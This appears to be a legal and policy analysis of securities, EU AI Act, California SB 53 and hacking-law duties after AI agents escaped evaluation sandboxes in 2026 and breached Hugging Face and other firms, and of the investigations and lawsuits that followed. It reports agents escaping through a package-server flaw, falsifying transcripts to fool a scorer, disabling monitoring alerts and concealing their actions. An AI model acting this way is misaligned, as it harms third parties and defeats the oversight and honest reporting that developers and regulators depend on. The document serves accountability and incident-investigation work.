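Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta were publicly traded when their models broke into other companies' systems. So was JFrog, which makes the package server software through which OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and Hugging Face began the year as private companies. By late 2025 news organisations had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, but Item 1.05 would apply to either lab only once it became a reporting company.

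The half-truth rule also applies to private companies, because Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security. The SEC brought fraud charges against the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018, though its shares had never traded on an exchange. An AI lab raising money from private investors would risk similar charges if it knowingly gave them a misleading account of a breach that mattered to their investment. But the owner of a hacked website who hadn't bought or sold shares in the lab couldn't sue under the rule.

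Neither Google nor Meta is known to have filed a Form 8-K about its breaches. Meta confirmed its breach through a spokesperson on 5 August. *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range* is a table of Form 8-K filings from 1 March to 18 August 2026. Its newest entry is a Levi Strauss filing on 7 August. If the table is complete, Meta filed nothing about its breach in the 11 days after the Levi Strauss filing. The table ends a month before Google's confirmation on 18 September, so it doesn't show whether Google filed anything afterwards.

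### Why the lab may have had nothing to report

Item 1.05 was written for companies whose own systems or information are at risk, not for companies that break into other people's systems. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. When Gemini entered three companies' systems, it endangered those companies' information. Unless it also endangered Google's own systems or information, Google arguably had no cybersecurity incident under this definition, however serious the intrusion was for the others.

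The SEC's definition of an incident might still cover Google's case. It includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own, and the SEC wrote that an accident can count. Irregular's test network was arguably a system that Google used, and the open connection might have put Google's own models or test data at risk. But then Google would be reporting a danger to itself. The definition fits OpenAI's case better, because the agents took over OpenAI's own package server. If OpenAI had been public, that takeover would probably have counted as an incident, even if the agents hadn't gone on to attack Hugging Face.

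JFrog's position is different again because OpenAI ran its own copy of the software, so agents could exploit a flaw in JFrog's product without touching JFrog's systems. JFrog might still have had to tell investors if the flaw threatened its sales, but Item 1.05 would be an awkward place to disclose that.

Even an incident that meets the definition has to be material to the company's own investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how large it would be, compared with the company's activity as a whole. A rough version of this compares the expected loss with a year's profit:

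$$m = \frac{p \times L}{E}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the loss, $L$ is its size and $E$ is the company's annual profit. Suppose a model's attack on the invented shop does $2 million of damage, and the lab's parent company is certain to pay for all of it. If the parent earns $100 billion a year, $m$ is 0.002 per cent. If the shop is instead a small public company that earns $10 million a year and has to bear the loss itself, $m$ is 20 per cent. The shop would probably have to file, but the lab's parent probably wouldn't, even though the lab caused the damage.

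Courts don't apply a fixed threshold for materiality, and the SEC expects companies to consider effects that are hard to price, including reputational harm, lost customers and the chance of litigation or regulatory action. A 10 per cent chance of a $5 billion loss is an expected loss of $500 million, which would be only half a per cent of that parent's profit. But an investor might reasonably care more about a breach if it suggested that the company couldn't control its most important product.

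In March 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risks, and the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue claims over those two reports, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Facebook, now Meta, had paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it knew that a developer had already misused it.

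Both cases concerned the company's own users, on whom its income depended. Investors in 2026 would have had to show that a break-in at an unrelated company mattered in the same way. They would also have needed a misleading statement, which might be easier to find. If either company knew what its models had done but later told investors only that a model *might* escape a test and attack somebody, its lawyers would have to explain how that differed from what Facebook had said.

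## Which AI incident laws exist, and whom would they have made report the 2026 breaches?

By 2026 the EU, California and New York had passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. None of these laws clearly required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach or the breaches on Irregular's test network. The laws require reports from the lab but not the evaluation vendor, and they mostly define an incident by deaths, injuries or very large losses.

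### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider (the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market) must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

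Under the Act, an incident is serious if AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Breaking into another company isn't on the list. Of the 2026 breaches, the namesake breach probably fits the definition best, because Claude retrieved people's chat histories and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But nobody has said publicly whether EU data protection law covered the breached site.

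The Act sets no deadline in days for reports under Article 55, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory promises to make a first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved in an incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

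If the five-day limit applied, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by 25 July, Anthropic's first report by 29 July, and Google's in early August, about six weeks before Google publicly confirmed its breaches. The limit may not have applied, because the code sets deadlines for serious incidents, and a cyberattack counts as one only if it meets the Act's definition.

The code also calls for the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, which no other AI law discussed here does. When the code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU hadn't explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to base it on. A lab whose vendor ran the test might not be able to reconstruct the full chain of events from its own records.

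Article 73 covers *high-risk systems*, such as AI that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most serious disruptions. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that it depends on. Article 73 wouldn't have covered the breaches described here, because they happened before even the original date and because a model taking a hacking test isn't a high-risk system on the market.

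### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Labs rarely publish how many operations they use in training, so outsiders can only presume that the models in the 2026 breaches exceed SB 53's threshold.

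*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Two of the law's four kinds of incident depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, including carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

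| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), resulting in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
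| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

A report to the state must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A lab could complete the report truthfully without naming the vendor or the victim, or explaining how the breach became possible. If the lab learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

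The public will see very little of these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Unlike securities law, the ban doesn't require anyone to have bought shares. It might cover OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which called its test environment "highly isolated" and left out the earlier takeover of the package server. California would first have to show that this description concerned catastrophic risk and not just ordinary security.

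### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The amendments brought the law close to California's, so it would probably raise the same difficulties about what counts as an incident.

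No federal statute or court ruling is known to have displaced either state's law. A December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an order can't repeal a state statute. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 can't either, because its commitments are voluntary. A company that publicly promised to report incidents and then didn't might still face a claim that it deceived its customers.

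SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule as a substitute if the rule is at least as strict, according to the reporting section reproduced by CounselStack. Developers could then comply with that rule instead, even if it didn't require them to report anything to California. CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents, wasn't in force by November.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | What the public sees | Status in early December 2026 |
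|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the code | Providers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing automatically | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | 2 to 15 days | Nothing automatically | Due from August 2026 at the earliest |
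| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | Reports go to the state, not the public | Due in January 2027 |

### Who would have had to report

The next table shows how each rule applies to the parties, assuming the RAISE Act had already been in force. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend either answer.

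| Party | EU Article 55 and the code | EU Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in the Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | Arguable for a released model, doubtful for the research prototype | No | Arguable, through the deception category only | Probably as in California |
| Labs in the Irregular breaches (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Arguable if the model was already on the EU market, especially if it read personal data | No | Probably not | Probably not |
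| Evaluation vendor (Irregular; none in the Hugging Face breach) | No | No | No, but it may report as a member of the public | No |
| Software supplier (JFrog, in the Hugging Face breach) | No | No | No, but it may report | No |
| Victims (Hugging Face and the companies entered from Irregular's network) | No | No | No, but they may report | No |

A supplier like JFrog may now have a duty to report under a different kind of law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules were set to start on 11 September 2026, requires software makers to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. But the Act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor" without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited JFrog's software on OpenAI's own server, and it is unclear whether an AI model can be a malicious actor.

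### Does a test count?

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations appears only in its deception category, and covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* went further than the statute when it reported in July that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure hacking skill, so if its agents also deceived OpenAI, the exclusion shouldn't apply.

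KQED may still be right that OpenAI didn't have to report. The agents deceived an automated scorer by falsifying some transcripts, but a court might not regard a tool that marks answers as a control or as monitoring. Escaping through a software flaw certainly subverted a control, but exploiting a flaw isn't the same as deceiving someone. The state would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point out that hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack nobody ordered, and OpenAI could reply that a stolen code repository falls far short of a billion dollars of damage.

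In October, OpenAI disclosed something that fits the deception category better. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that agents the company was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently doing real work rather than being tested. But disabling a monitor is reportable only if the agent used deception and the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

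The Irregular breaches fit SB 53's deception category poorly. Anthropic reported that Claude did not try to conceal its actions in its four breaches. Mythos 5 did conceal its actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test, but it deceived strangers on GitHub, and the category covers only deception of the developer.

### Why the harm has to happen first

California's legislators chose this narrow definition. Amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a definition similar to SB 1047's in 2025, before the amendments.

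The Hugging Face breach closely matches both of those descriptions, although the state would still have had to show the increase in risk. The best reason for narrowing the definition is that models constantly do things nobody requested, and an office that receives thousands of reports about harmless incidents could miss the report that matters. But if the law requires a report only after an injury, the office learns less from near misses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told KQED that SB 53 is still strong but that the work isn't done.

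### Models nobody has released

SB 53 covers a model from the start of training, even if no one outside the company ever uses it. It therefore covered OpenAI's research prototype and Anthropic's unreleased research model, if they were large enough, and only the law's definition of an incident excluded their breaches from mandatory reporting.

The EU's AI Act is weaker here because it doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes at that stage. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers the summer's incidents.

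The Commission could reply in three ways. First, the exemption covers only what happens before release, and OpenAI described only the more capable of its models as pre-release. Claude Opus 4.7, which broke into the namesake company, may also have been on the market by then. Second, Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use, which would mean little if the Act never applied during development. Third, the exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to cover a model loose on the internet, but the Act's definition suggests a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental sandbox leak doesn't fit well.

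The first reply is the strongest. But if the EU relies on it, a lab's duties will depend on which of its models did the damage, and the fewest rules will apply to the most capable and least understood models. When a released model and a prototype attack together, as they did at Hugging Face, investigators would have to work out which model did what before anyone knew whether the law applied.

### A vendor that develops no model

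Irregular isn't a provider under the EU Act or a frontier developer under SB 53, because it doesn't develop the models it tests. SB 53 requires the lab to report no matter who was running the model. But the lab's 15 days to report start when it discovers the incident, and no AI law requires the vendor to tell the lab about it.

Suppose a vendor finds a reportable breach on 1 May and tells the lab, its client, on 1 August. The lab's report is due on 16 August, 107 days after the vendor found the breach, and neither company has missed a deadline. Data breach laws close this gap by requiring a vendor to warn the owner of the data. Under the EU's code, signatories should make it easy for other companies to report incidents to them, but this helps only if those companies want to report. A lab could also require prompt notice in its contract with the vendor.

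The UK AI Security Institute is in a similar position because it runs other companies' models and develops none of its own. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) carried the institute's August statement about its own test. Neither the EU's rules nor California's required the institute to publish that statement.

### What anyone is known to have filed

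When OpenAI came forward, it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported. The spokesperson didn't say which authorities, when, or whether any law had required the communication.

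No reports to California's Office of Emergency Services about any of these breaches are public, but SB 53 keeps such reports confidential, so companies may still have filed some. No formal incident report to the EU's AI Office is public either, although OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office some documents by October. There is no public information about filings by Meta, Irregular or Google, though Google reportedly thinks the US government should know.

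Most of the information that authorities are known to have received came after they asked for it. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states. Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. Its announcement, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), described a "massive" data breach, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's report that the agents had opened five customer datasets. California served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

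The questions produced at least one number that hadn't been public. California says in its later lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the state losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a definition of losing control, readers can't tell whether most of these were break-ins or agents that briefly reached a website they shouldn't have.

### California sues OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, pay penalties and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

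His central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's August report supports the first claim, since it shows that the company resumed testing soon after the package server takeover. The deception claim will depend more on exactly what OpenAI had promised, and to whom.

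One allegation in the state's complaint doesn't match OpenAI's August report. The state says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI reported that its own responders found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July while dealing with a separate alert, and then contacted Hugging Face. The state may mean that Hugging Face's public announcement came first, or OpenAI may have told the state something different. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves.

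Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that's accurate, most of what OpenAI gave investigators was the partial account it had already made public.

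OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it is weaker as a defence because a problem every lab knew about was easier to foresee.

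The penalties could be small or very large. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control, counted as one violation each, would cost at most

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 = \$200{,}000$$

A court that instead counted every Californian customer who had seen a misleading promise might reach an enormous total. The nuisance claim treats OpenAI's testing as a danger that the court should order the company to remove, so Bonta will have to show that the danger has continued since Hugging Face shut the agents out. The complaint probably emphasises the other incidents for this reason. He has some support from a 2017 California appeals court decision that allowed a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier.

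California's earlier experience with SB 53 may help explain why Bonta's case leads with older laws. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their own choosing and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

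Four advocacy groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of either without an injury. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is future catastrophe.

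### The European Commission's questions

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

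Those topics suggest that the Commission is looking at more than late reporting. Article 55 also requires providers to test their models, reduce serious risks and keep the models secure. These duties may suit the case better than the reporting duty, because the Commission wouldn't have to prove that a "serious incident" had occurred. It would still have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply.

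Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal cases could open within the month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the decision may slip into January, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

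The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. This protects against half-truths better than anything in SB 53's reporting form, and it doesn't depend on investors. But it covers only the answers to questions the Commission thinks to ask. The October report described the Anthropic case as access to three organisations, although Anthropic had disclosed a fourth breach in September.

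Google and Meta don't appear in the reported plans. The Commission may have good reasons for leaving them out, or may be questioning them privately. If it isn't questioning them, two companies that published long technical accounts will face investigation before two that said much less, which would give other labs less reason to publish.

### Why hacking laws fit badly

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but usually only if a person meant to do it. The main US offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". In Britain, the person must also know that the access is unauthorised. A model isn't a person in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at the lab or the vendor intended the break-in. Their staff intended the models to hack practice machines, and nothing public suggests that anyone intended them to break into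 a real company's computers.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally done the same to Hugging Face, people would call it espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. The comparison conveys how serious the intrusion was, but in the OpenAI case it was not intentional.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". His statement helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal position, because someone who deliberately breaks into a network out of curiosity can still commit an offence. OpenAI is protected legally because none of its staff seems to have chosen the target or known about the break-in while it was happening.

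Carelessness generally isn't enough for these offences. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the package server takeover may have been negligent, or even reckless, but it doesn't by itself show an intent to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have a much better case if staff had learned that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue. It therefore matters when staff learned what the agent was doing, and most of those dates come from the company's own records.

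Hacking laws still work against a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to attack a victim, as they would with any other tool. A negligence claim suits accidents better, since the victim would have to prove only that the lab or the vendor failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. But the victim would first have to know which company to sue.

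## Who can establish what happened when the parties disagree?

A company that can't identify an intruder in its systems can still go to court. In the United States it can sue an unnamed defendant and demand records from the internet companies the intruder used. In England it can ask the court to order an innocent third party to identify the wrongdoer. The company may learn whom to sue in either of these ways, but to find out what happened, somebody still has to compare the records that the lab, the vendor and the victim each hold, and four kinds of investigator might do that.

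| Investigator | Who appoints it | What it can see | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired forensic firm | One of the companies involved, often through its lawyers | Its client's systems and records | No | The client |
| Independent evaluator | The lab, by agreement | Whatever the lab agrees to show | No | The evaluator, though the lab can usually remove confidential material |
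| Public board | A government | What companies volunteer or the law lets it demand | Air-accident boards can; the US cyber board couldn't | The board or the government |
| Court | The state, once somebody brings a case | What each side can demand from the other and from outsiders | Yes | The judge, unless a settlement ends the case first |

### When only the lab has looked

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six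 important decisions in each campaign.

Unlike the 2026 test breaches, this was a deliberate attack by a customer, but outsiders had the same trouble checking Anthropic's account. Anthropic named none of the victims, so outsiders could not ask them what happened. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected to their complete absence and thought existing defences would probably catch the attackers' ordinary hacking tools. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected that the account's real purpose was to frighten governments into regulating freely downloadable models.

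Anthropic said it was publishing to help defenders, and that it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained more generally that the company withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to leave out the victims' names, which are arguably the victims' to disclose, but weaker reasons to leave out the indicators, because Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts and the hackers presumably knew they had been found.

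The charge of marketing also seems overdone. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that didn't work, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. But if a model's output lists logins it never obtained, the transcript can overstate a breach, and only the victim's server logs can correct it. Anthropic corrected one error the day after publication, replacing "thousands of requests per second" with thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could have suspected the original figure was wrong, but only Anthropic had the records to correct it.

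### The hired firm and its lawyers

After a serious breach, a company usually hires a forensic firm, which can search its client's systems in more detail than any other outsider. The client decides what happens to the findings, and in the United States the law may let it keep them secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the *work-product doctrine* protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a lab can't make its transcripts privileged by giving them to a lawyer, but it may be able to protect an investigator's explanation of them.

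In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to incidents. After the bank discovered the breach, it and its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, except that Mandiant would now answer to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

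In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report it had commissioned, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The judges had to decide whether the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report even if nobody had sued, and they thought it would have. The bank had first paid for the work from a business budget, and it had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, so the report had uses besides the lawsuit.

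The ruling helps people who want to know how a breach happened, but it also gives companies a reason to write less down. The retailer Target had protected a report from disclosure in 2015 by running two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), a study by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods based on more than sixty interviews, found that lawyers often tell forensic firms to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all. If a lab's lawyers did this after an AI-caused breach, the lab could give a court every log it asked for and still have no document explaining them.

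Courts can force companies, including vendors that aren't being sued, to produce evidence. But they answer only the questions the parties bring to them, often years later. SolarWinds' case never reached trial, and California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests that even a government can have trouble getting what it asks for.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face breach with a Redwood researcher, had no power to compel anything. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and put its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of METR's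 work, though METR could say whether it considered the cuts important.

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. It invited the researchers back after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. That agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, so if the investigation had ended after two days, the researchers would have misunderstood who was organising much of the work.

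OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, and some of the rest appeared in public only as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might discourage labs from inviting investigators again, and that this had influenced some of what they wrote and redacted, though they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

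METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether any agent had deceived people. The researchers would also look for the training runs that had encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it could answer many of the questions about the agents' behaviour, but its remit excluded the company's fixes and the earlier incidents in training.

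Anthropic went further in October and announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, noted that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

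How much a lab's power to withhold facts matters depends on the subject. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public facts it could publish. METR found that they had cut almost nothing important to its conclusions. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

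It helps that readers of that report know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. An account of a breach might omit less, since a competitor would learn little from a vendor's firewall settings. Evidence about how a lab trained the model would be harder to publish, and Anthropic's later diagnosis of its own breaches depended partly on such evidence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

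In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

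The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

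The rule about employees protects OpenAI from having a junior engineer's guess published as fact. It also gives the company some control over a kind of evidence that investigators often need. If somebody raised a concern in a meeting and a manager dismissed it, transcripts won't show it, and Apollo couldn't report it without OpenAI's confirmation or other proof.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but argued that it didn't do what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed.

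By early December Apollo was complaining too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment to mean "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from Nightingale researchers that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

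OpenAI said in November that Apollo would get selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring records, which is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. The assessment has two stages, so OpenAI may mean that wider access comes later. The signed terms would probably settle the question. Apollo could at least make the disagreement public, which a hired forensic firm generally couldn't.

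Who should pay evaluators is another unsettled question. Anthropic also has an evaluation agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

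Most of these assessments concern models and safeguards in general, though evaluators already working inside a lab could start on an incident sooner than new ones. Even full access to a lab covers only that party's records. An evaluator at Anthropic can read Claude's transcripts, but needs consent from Irregular, the vendor, to see its network settings and from the victim to see the server logs.

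### Three dismissals and a dispute about METR

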